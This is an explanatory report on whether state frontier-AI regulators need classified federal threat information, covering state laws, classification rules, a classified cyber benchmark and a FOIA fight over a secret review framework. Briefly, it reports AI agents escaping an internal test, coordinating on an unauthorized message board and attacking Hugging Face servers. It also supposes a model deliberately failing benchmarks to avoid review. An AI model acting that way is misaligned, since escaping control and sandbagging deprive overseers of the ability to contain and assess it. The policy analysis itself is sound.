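# State regulators' lack of access to classified threat information on frontier AI

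## Frontier AI rules, state regulators and government secrets

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. These laws partly address national security dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Some federal information about those dangers is classified, and state regulators ordinarily cannot see it. Opponents of the laws argue that without this information, a state has no sound basis for deciding how strict to be. Defenders answer that the laws mainly require companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and that officials can receive these reports without seeing classified information. The disagreement dates from 2024, when California's legislature passed an early bill of this kind, and it contributes to a wider debate over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal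 law.

### Frontier models and the three dangers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to run a chatbot, write software or help plan an experiment. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so the states measure the amount of computing used in training instead. California's law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to the copy of the statute in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025). A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many different tasks. Developers must count the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or other material modification, so a model can cross the threshold after its first version.

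The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition. All three laws impose their heavier duties only on a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such models and, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

The dispute about secrets concerns biological weapons, cyberattacks, and foreign theft or espionage. One fear is that a model might guide someone without specialist training through making or releasing a pathogen. Another is that a model might find and exploit software flaws, or help a person do so, faster than defenders can repair them.

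The state laws cover both of these through the term "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type. One is expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Another is a model carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to a serious crime such as murder or theft, with "no meaningful human oversight". On its face, that wording leaves out a human hacker who closely directs a model as a tool. The laws also list a model evading the control of its developer or user, which is mostly not part of the argument about secrets. They exclude information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation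 model.

Theft is a different problem because the model is the target. A spy would most want the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Someone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The federal government has economic and military reasons, as well as safety reasons, to prevent such theft. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries" (Federal Register, 2026). The theft of a model does not by itself meet the state definition of catastrophic risk. The state laws address it in other ways, chiefly by requiring large developers to describe how they secure the weights of unreleased models.

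### How classification works

Classified information is information that the federal government has formally restricted because its disclosure could damage national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains that Congress has legislated on parts of the subject, but presidents have more often set the rules by executive order. President Obama issued the current basic text, Executive Order 13526, in December 2009, and the National Archives' *Executive Order 13526* (2009) gives it in full.

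The power to classify information in the first place belongs only to the President and Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and federal officials to whom one of these has delegated the power in writing. Governors and state agencies do not have it. To classify information, an official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The information must also fall into one of eight categories. Several of these could clearly cover knowledge about AI: intelligence sources and methods, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure, and weapons of mass destruction.

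To be classified, information must also belong to the federal government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. This condition matters for AI because a company that tests its own model and gets an alarming result has not created a classified document. The same test could produce one if the company ran it for a federal agency.

The order provides three levels of classification, according to the harm that an official expects from disclosure:

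- Confidential, for information whose release could cause damage to national security
- Secret, where the damage could be serious
- Top Secret, where it could be "exceptionally grave"

Officials must not classify information if they have significant doubt about whether it needs classification, and must choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about which level applies. Anyone who copies or summarizes classified material must carry its markings over to the new document, so a memo that paraphrases the classified part of a report has the same classification as that part.

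To read such material, a person needs a favorable finding of eligibility from a federal agency, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. The finding of eligibility, usually called a security clearance, means that the government trusts the person with classified information up to a stated level. Need to know means that the person needs the particular piece of information for official work. For example, a state emergency planner might hold a Secret clearance because she works on protecting dams. Her clearance would be high enough for a federal agency's Secret report on attempts to steal model weights, but she would have no right to read it unless her own duties called for it and someone in the federal government agreed that they did.

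Much sensitive government information falls below the lowest classification level. The federal government generally calls it controlled unclassified information. It includes power station vulnerabilities, police files and trade secrets that companies give to regulators. People need a lawful government purpose to read it, but not a security clearance. Officials can often share information at this lower level. Executive Order 13526 directs them, where practicable, to put a small classified portion of a document in a separate addendum, or to prepare a version at the lowest possible classification level or in unclassified form.

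States also keep some frontier AI documents confidential. All three state frontier AI laws exempt companies' incident reports from public-records requests, and California and Illinois limit access to reports on a developer's internal use of its models to staff with a "specific need to know". The federal government uses similar wording for classified information, but these reports are confidential under state law and are unrelated to security clearances.

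### Capability evaluations and threat information

The national security risk from frontier AI has at least two parts, and different people hold the evidence for each. People who argue about this risk often treat it as a single quantity that somebody either knows or does not know.

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. The best-known recent case is that of Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic gave a restricted release in April 2026. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, Mythos could identify thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems on its own. To establish a fact like this, a tester needs access to the model, software to try it on and the skill to judge the results, but doesn't need to know of anyone planning an attack.

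Threat information is knowledge of who intends to cause harm, by what means and with what resources. When the Illinois law was signed, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said that AI systems had already played a part in an attack on a municipal water and drainage utility (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The attack is public knowledge, but threat information would include who carried it out, whether a foreign government paid them, how skilled they are, and whether they have picked another utility. An investigator might learn some of this from the utility's own computer logs. Other details might come only from an informant or an intercepted message, which are sources that governments classify.

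Threat information and capability evaluations can each be public or classified. Federal agencies publish warnings about particular hacking groups, for example. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes how Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models. A model that meets the resulting threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". This term is easily confused with "frontier model" in state law, which means a model that passes a published computing threshold.

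### The state laws and the agencies in charge

The first of these bills was California's SB 1047, introduced by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) described its terms while it awaited the governor's decision. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and also met a computing threshold. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", including the spread of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would also have had to keep the ability to shut a model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy, which appeared in June 2025 and emphasized transparency.

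Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that lead. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety legislation in the nation and SB 1047 a stricter version of it.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the final, amended version on March 27, 2026. The amendment adopted California's computing and revenue thresholds, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), though New York kept a much shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

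Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Starting January 1, 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state. The requirements to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit take effect a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as having the same core template. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced similar bills.

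The federal government has been trying to limit state regulation of AI. According to CSIS, a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state laws it considers cumbersome.

None of the three states created a standalone AI regulator. In California, companies send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Every year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review whether the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer still fit the technology, and recommend changes to the legislature. New York gave the work to a new office inside its Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers, and charges the large developers for the cost. In Illinois, the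 responsible body is a single agency, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which shares much of the work with the state's attorney general. In all three states, the power to sue companies for penalties belongs to the attorney general.

Two of these bodies come from emergency management and one from financial supervision. Each may share the incident reports it receives with other parts of government, and the California and Illinois statutes name the federal government as a possible recipient. State legislatures, however, cannot require the federal government to share information in return.

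The question is whether state regulators need classified federal information to set and enforce sound rules for frontier AI and, if so, for which rules.

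## The argument that states cannot set risk rules without intelligence

The claim that states need classified information to regulate frontier AI became an explicit part of the case against state regulation in 2026. In 2024, when California's legislature was debating SB 1047, the bill's best-known critics argued instead that the federal government had more expertise, or that nobody yet knew enough about AI safety to legislate.

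### The dispute over SB 1047

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the House Science Committee, wrote to Senator Wiener on August 7, 2024, to oppose his bill. Her main objection, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), was that the bill made developers liable for "critical harms" when they had no standardized tests to determine with confidence whether a model might cause one. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would lead to mass casualties, and thought the bill neglected demonstrable problems such as discrimination and misinformation. If she was right, the federal government lacked the evidence too, and security clearances would not have provided it to state regulators.

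On August 15, Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They saw "very little public safety benefit" in it, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Four days later, she and Representative Anna Eshoo wrote to the speaker of the state assembly. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) added the argument that the state should defer to Congress because the federal interest in the subject was substantial. AI crosses borders, they wrote, and only the federal government can negotiate with other countries about it. California could restrict the release of an open model, but a developer could publish the same model from another state and Californians could download it. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make biological or chemical weapons. They welcomed the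 public reporting requirements that Wiener had just added to the bill.

OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener its own letter on August 21, in which its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks belong with federal agencies that have "in-depth policy and technical expertise". He listed the Commerce Department, the National Security Council, and the defense and intelligence agencies among them. He warned that if states competed with these agencies for a small pool of specialists, expertise would be spread too thin everywhere. States, he wrote, could deal with matters such as bias in hiring, deepfakes and the building of data centers. Kwon valued the intelligence agencies for their resources and knowledge, but did not mention classified information or security clearances.

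Senator Scott Wiener answered the same day in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), saying that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill". This is nearly fair, because although Kwon objected to state agencies overseeing safety plans about weapons, he did not dispute that companies should write such plans or test their models. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but doubted that it would, and noted that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress. He also argued that national security could only benefit from companies thoroughly testing whether their products could cause a catastrophe.

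To support this last point, Wiener cited endorsements of the bill from Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Shanahan thought the bill addressed the most dangerous near-term risks "in practical and feasible ways" and hoped it would lead to more discussion between industry and every level of government, according to Payment Expert's *CA Senator defends 'highly reasonable' SB 1047 AI bill against OpenAI concerns*.

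Both men had held posts that routinely involve classified information, and evidently neither saw California's lack of it as a reason to oppose this bill. Their support is only modest evidence, though, because they had left those posts, and Shanahan gave his opinion of the bill without revealing any intelligence behind it. A serving official might have disagreed for reasons they could not disclose.

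When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, he disagreed with anyone who thought that California had no role in regulating AI's potential national security implications (Newsom 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, but that it had to rest on empirical evidence and science. He objected that SB 1047 selected models by their cost and computing power, although smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting.

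Newsom wanted evidence about what AI systems could do and how quickly they were improving. As examples of the right kind of work, he cited the guidance on national security risks that the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) was then developing, and studies by California's own agencies of how AI might threaten the state's critical infrastructure. Lofgren praised the veto but took the opposite view of the states' role, saying in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that the issue "should be handled at the federal level".

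### The appeal to classified systems

By early 2026, SB 53 was in force in California and New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised both laws in a Fox News opinion article, *AI raises the stakes for national security*, but argued that the federal government should handle the most serious risks (Lehane, 2026). Preventing them, he wrote, takes technical expertise and "classified systems that only the federal government possesses". A state acting alone often has to rely on liability, which means holding a company responsible after harm occurs. Lehane pointed to car safety, where federal rules on seatbelts and airbags apply before a car is sold and lawsuits come second. He saw CAISI, which can test models before their wide release, as the equivalent for AI.

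Lehane did not specify what he meant by "classified systems." The term could refer to intelligence about people who are planning attacks, restricted data for testing a model, or the secure computers on which such a test would run. A state without the intelligence has trouble judging how many groups want a biological weapon, while a state without the data or the computers cannot carry out certain capability evaluations.

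His point about liability is easier to check, and it does not hold up well. SB 53's publication and reporting duties applied whether or not anyone had sued over a harm. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers, as Kohler described it, to assess before releasing a model whether it could cause a critical harm. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Whether disclosure prevents much harm is debatable, but states have options other than liability.

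Lehane set out a narrower position on July 15, 2026, nine days after Illinois enacted its law, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). He supported the main elements of all three state laws: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and, as in Illinois, independent audits. But he warned against "mission creep", arguing that states should not manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews better suited to federal experts. He wrote that those experts have the resources, expertise, "access to classified systems", and capacity to work closely with companies. Classified access was therefore one of four reasons he gave for federal responsibility in these areas, and he did not use it to argue against state disclosure rules.

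But he did not want the states to keep this role indefinitely. OpenAI's plan for federal legislation, published that June, would write the recent state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in the outcome because it has to obey these laws. Its president helps fund a super PAC, a political spending group, that is trying to get state AI laws preempted, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*. These interests are a good reason to examine the company's argument carefully, but the argument could still be right.

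### Access, expertise and authority

When people say that the security risks of AI are a federal matter, they may mean that states lack the information, the skills, or the legal power to regulate them. Each of these can be true without the others. Suppose a federal agency gave a California emergency official a clearance and showed her a secret report about a group trying to obtain a pathogen. She might still be unable to tell whether a model's laboratory instructions would work. Even if she could, she could not enforce a state rule that Congress had preempted.

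In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), Yiqin Fu and Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, give a careful version of the argument from expertise, drawing on how Congress treated earlier technologies. The Food and Drug Administration employs thousands of scientists, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors on site at every commercial nuclear facility. Most state agencies could not do comparable work. They think frontier AI is similar when it comes to the development of general-purpose models and the extreme risks from them, such as the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Federal agencies already have scientists and national security specialists, and can recruit more far more easily than states can.

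This argument would apply just as well if the government published every intelligence report it held. Fu and Phillips-Robins acknowledged that the United States had a long way to go to match the technical capacity of Britain's AI Security Institute, so some of the federal expertise was still only planned at the time. They thought state experiments with transparency rules might be valuable in the near term.

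States can also borrow expertise. After the veto, Newsom's expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, helped write the report, and Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who had supported the bill, reviewed the draft. SB 53 put the group's recommendations into law, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. Such advice helps a legislature write a statute, but an agency that had to test new models every few months would need permanent staff. The comparison with the Food and Drug Administration is more persuasive for that kind of testing.

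The legal argument is that states lack the authority to set these rules. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, presented it to a House subcommittee in September 2025. In his *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), he maintained that threats to national security and economic stability put the regulation of frontier models "squarely and exclusively" under the national government. His main example was biological weapons, which AI had made easier to create while defenses lagged behind. He argued that Congress's failure to act on such a national problem does not give states permission to act. This directly answers Wiener and Newsom, who both relied on congressional inaction.

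Frazier also objected to the effects of one state's law on people elsewhere. The Supreme Court had let California ban the sale of pork from animals raised in certain conditions, but he considered AI models different because a company cannot carry out 50 separate months-long training runs to suit 50 states. If California's rules change how a company trains its model, people in other states get the changed model without having had a vote on the rules. This is a serious concern about rules that affect training, but a much weaker objection to a duty to file reports, because a company can report on the same model to several states. Frazier would let states require disclosure "in particular contexts", as part of regulating how people use AI.

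He did not mention classified information, and his argument does not depend on it. If the Constitution reserves frontier AI to the national government, California could not regulate it even with full access to intelligence. That premise is contestable, because states ordinarily may legislate to protect public safety unless the Constitution or a valid federal law prevents them. A federal law barring states from regulating AI development would also add little if the Constitution already barred them. Yet OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that preempting state laws "will require an act of Congress", according to the National Law Review, which also quotes later recommendations to forbid states to regulate AI development, partly because of its "national security implications".

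Many state leaders agree that Washington should lead on national risks. In September 2026, 23 states urged Congress to regulate AI and warned of dangers to national security and infrastructure (ABC News, *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*, 2026). Two months later, a bipartisan council of governors proposed that the federal government address national and international risks while states protect their own residents (Stanciuc, *'Humans must stay in control'*, 2026). The governors also asked Congress to be careful about overriding state laws. They can believe that the federal government should address national risks without conceding that states have no legal power to act.

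### The premises of the access argument

The argument from access needs more steps than its short public statements suggest. Lehane's remarks and the earlier appeals to federal knowledge can be combined into five premises:

1. A sound rule on biological, cyber or espionage risks must be calibrated, meaning that its threshold, stringency and scope are in proportion to the risk.
2. Nobody can judge the size of the risk without threat information.
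3. The threat information that matters is classified.
4. State regulators cannot get it.
5. A state rule made without it is worse than no state rule.

If all five are true, states should leave these risks alone.

The first premise holds for some rules better than others. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Fu and Phillips-Robins described in 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or costly incidents. To enforce that ban, someone would have to decide how much risk is reasonable, which may well depend on who is likely to misuse the model. Legislators who write a duty to report accidents must also decide which companies and events to cover, because a rule that is too broad will produce more reports than the regulator has time to read. But they can estimate that burden from public facts about the companies and the regulator's staff.

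The second premise leaves out how much of the risk depends on the model. Kohler recounts that when Anthropic gave measured support to SB 1047 in 2024, it cited its work with experts in biological and cyber defense, which suggested that serious misuse could be possible within one to three years. Anthropic could offer legislators this forecast without a classified briefing. The evidence Newsom requested in his veto message was also mainly about capabilities. Regulators still need threat information to estimate how often people will try to misuse a model, and they may need that estimate to choose between a cheap precaution and an expensive one.

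The third premise is only partly true, because public warnings and companies' own tests also supply evidence. Some material is unavailable for reasons other than classification. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration had still not released its framework for frontier models, and that it was unclear who had access to it. If a document is unpublished but not classified, a state needs federal permission to see it, but its officials may not need clearances.

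The fourth premise is usually true, but only because of federal decisions about clearances and classification, which could change. It supports more information sharing at least as well as it supports a ban on state rules. Opponents of state rules would need a further reason to prefer the ban. They might argue that giving secrets to officials in many states would create too many chances for a leak.

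Wiener and Newsom disagreed with their critics most directly over the fifth premise, which compares a state rule with its alternative. As long as Congress has no law of its own, that alternative may be a decision by the company, whose managers may not have seen the intelligence either. But a mistaken rule can do real damage. Lehane wanted defenders of critical infrastructure to get the most capable models quickly, to stay ahead of attackers. A state that delayed a model that was good at finding software flaws might leave hospitals exposed for longer. The danger is greatest when a rule can block a release. A requirement to publish a safety plan is less likely to cause such harm, although it still takes up some of a company's time.

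### A worked example

A simple calculation can show when secret threat information would alter a regulator's decision. Suppose that the regulator is considering a safety measure against one type of attack. The expected loss, meaning the average loss per year over a long period, is:

**expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that the model makes the difference × harm**

The middle term is the probability that an attempt succeeds with the model's help when it would otherwise have failed. If this probability is 5 percent and a successful attack causes $1 billion in harm, the level of property damage in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, each attempt adds $50 million to the expected loss.

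The regulator does not know how often people will try. Public evidence is consistent with one attempt every ten years and also with two attempts a year. The expected loss is $5 million in the first case and $100 million in the second. All these figures are invented for illustration.

Now suppose the measure would halve the loss. The table compares a version that costs $1 million a year with one that costs $20 million.

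| Attempts per year | Expected yearly loss | Loss avoided by the measure | Net result at a cost of $1 million | Net result at a cost of $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $5 million | $2.5 million | gain of $1.5 million | loss of $17.5 million |
| 2 | $100 million | $50 million | gain of $49 million | gain of $30 million |

The cheap measure is worth its cost at both rates, so a classified report showing which rate is correct would not change the regulator's decision. The expensive measure is worth its cost only at the higher rate, so the same report could determine whether the regulator adopts it.

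The measure avoids $25 million of expected loss per attempt, so the cheap version breaks even at 0.04 attempts a year, or one every 25 years, and the expensive version at 0.8 a year. Intelligence that lowered an estimate from 0.5 to 0.2 attempts a year would greatly change the regulator's view of the threat but not the choice, because both estimates are between the two break-even points. Secret threat information matters to the choice only if it could move the estimate across one of them.

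Even then, a regulator without the report can still make a reasoned choice. If she considers the two rates equally likely, she would adopt the expensive measure, because it avoids $26.25 million a year on average, which is $6.25 million more than it costs. With a perfectly reliable report, she would adopt it only when the rate was high, for an average gain of $15 million a year. The report is therefore worth $8.75 million a year to her in deciding on the expensive measure, and nothing in deciding on the cheap one. That cost of being uninformed is a reason for the federal government to share what it knows.

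The example treats all attempts as alike, but a skilled group may need the model less than an amateur does and may cause more harm. The 5 percent figure could be just as uncertain as the number of attempts. If the true figure were 50 percent, the expected loss would be ten times higher, and a regulator would learn this more from capability evaluations than from intelligence about attackers. Some of those evaluations may also rely on classified data. The calculation also assumes that the measure works, but attackers might switch to another model.

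Averages are also a poor guide to disasters. Many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a small chance of mass death, and no dollar figure fully captures the loss of 50 lives. The harm from stolen model weights is hard to quantify because much of it would be to the country's military or economic position. Federal officials are better placed than a state agency to judge that harm, regardless of access to classified information.

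Finally, the intelligence agencies may not know the number of attempts either. Cyberattacks are common enough to count, although victims miss some and conceal others. Attempts to make a biological weapon with AI would be rare and secret, and past cases may be a poor guide to the behavior of people who have only just gained access to a capable model. An agency might know a great deal about one plot and still have no reliable yearly rate. In that case, a cleared state official could learn something useful about who was dangerous, but she would be about as uncertain as before when choosing between the cheap measure and the expensive one.

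## What the federal government knows about frontier models and keeps secret

The amount of important information that is classified varies with the type of danger. Federal law treats nuclear weapon designs differently from other secrets, and companies sometimes learn what their models can do before federal officials do. A public executive order describes what the government has decided to classify about cyberattacks.

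### Cyber capabilities

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, traces Executive Order 14409 to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities in April 2026. Anthropic had therefore discovered and publicly disclosed these abilities before President Trump signed the order on June 2.

Section 3(a) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The process must also produce the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most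 sensitive computer systems, makes that determination after consulting White House officials and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

The order directs the agencies to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but does not list state regulators as recipients. It mentions state and local authorities only in section 2, as possible recipients of defensive tools, along with rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The omission does not stop the NSA from briefing a state regulator who has a clearance and a need to know. But neither states nor developers can insist on a briefing, because the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the federal government.

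Suppose the benchmark consists of 200 practice networks and a model becomes covered once it can break into 120 of them. The developer's own tests may already show that its model is very good at breaking into networks, and a state regulator could learn about those tests from the developer. But without help from federal officials, the developer doesn't know which networks the NSA uses, how the NSA scores a partial success, or that the threshold is 120. The government has classified its test, its threshold, and any results it chooses not to share.

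The order does not explain why the process must be classified, but there are plausible reasons. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do well on them, or to fail them deliberately and avoid review. Some tasks might involve unrepaired software flaws. A published threshold could also show foreign governments which abilities worry the NSA. These are strong reasons to hide the tasks but weaker reasons to hide a general description of the threshold, which could show a state how serious the covered category is without revealing any tasks.

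Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert can catch an error. A state that knew only that a model was "covered" could not tell if the benchmark was poorly designed. And because the threshold measures only cyber capabilities, a model might fall below it and still give expert help with a dangerous virus.

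CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, also reportedly evaluates models before release, according to *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a California state senator's court filing about federal secrecy. CAISI is a civilian body and can publish its findings, as it did in September 2025 with an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The NSA is now taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing program, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), but the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. If more of the testing moves from CAISI to the NSA, states will probably learn less from it.

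Some of the best evidence about cyber capabilities has come from companies and independent researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on August 26. On the same day, two independent organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' actions. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Any state official could read these accounts without a clearance, and they describe a real attack rather than a benchmark's imitation of one.

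### The voluntary framework

Section 3(b) of the order called for a second product, a voluntary framework for cooperation between the government and AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and help choose those partners. These organizations get early access partly to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. The order did not require anyone to classify the framework.

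Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license for releasing a model. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created one anyway. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy, and suspended access to both models worldwide. While the controls were in place, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The department lifted the controls on June 30. They rested on a legal power separate from the order, and OpenAI described its decision as cooperation, but it would have had good reason to agree after seeing a competitor suspend two models at such short notice.

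The administration met its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and on August 4 White House staff went over the finished framework with a larger group of companies. The public did not see it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. A White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

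People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A closed-source model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. According to press reports collected in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the government would hold the model in a high-security environment during the 30-day review and log all access to it, and even the company's employees would have restricted access. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the review.

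The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, including leading Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said that a system for voluntary cooperation before release "was never going to be the right tool" for them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. A state that adopted the federal designation as its own test of danger would therefore miss any open model, however capable.

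Reporters have mostly described procedure, such as who may open the model and for how long. A state can learn little from these details about how dangerous a model is, but they matter because a legislature cannot easily avoid duplicating or contradicting federal procedure it cannot see.

### The disclosure fight

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal agencies for the framework, the names of the companies taking part, and the legal authority the agencies were relying on. It made the request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone the right to request federal records, subject to exemptions. After receiving no records, the group sued on September 1. In its complaint, it says it wants only the unclassified rules for taking part and for deciding who gets access, not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

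Becker supported the suit by describing how the secrecy affected California's legislature, which was considering SB 813. The bill would create voluntary AI standards and a process for designating independent organizations to verify whether models met them. Those standards might cover cybersecurity and the theft of models, which the federal framework reportedly covers too. Becker said that legislators could not decide whether to copy, supplement or depart from the federal rules because "no member of the Legislature is permitted to read the federal framework". He added that they had to write the bill under threat of preemption by a federal government whose rules they could not see.

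This is the most concrete evidence that secrecy has impeded a state's work on frontier AI, although it comes from a supporter of the bill and the lawsuit. Becker asked for procedures so that the two sets of rules would fit together. He did not say that California needed intelligence about attackers to write its standards. In August, the White House could have met his request by emailing the document to California officials.

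Several senators also wrote to the administration to ask for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. In mid-September, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records. Images of the pages in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) show that officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance.

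On October 30, the government went further and refused to release any part of a set of 30 records totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's letter and its list of the documents. The records are a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31, a draft executive order from May, and 28 messages to AI companies, nearly all of them emails, that identify the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

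The government withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1, which protects national security information. The exemption covers only properly classified information, yet in August the White House had described the framework as unclassified. The August statement may have been careless or overlooked some classified passages, or officials may have classified the document later. Executive Order 13526 allows them to do so even after someone has requested a document under FOIA, if it has not been properly released to the public and a senior official takes part in or directs the decision. If the document was already classified when company employees read it, they should have had clearances.

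If the classification claim is valid, state officials now need more than the White House's permission to read the framework. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claim as of early November, and the October letter is the government's latest known position.

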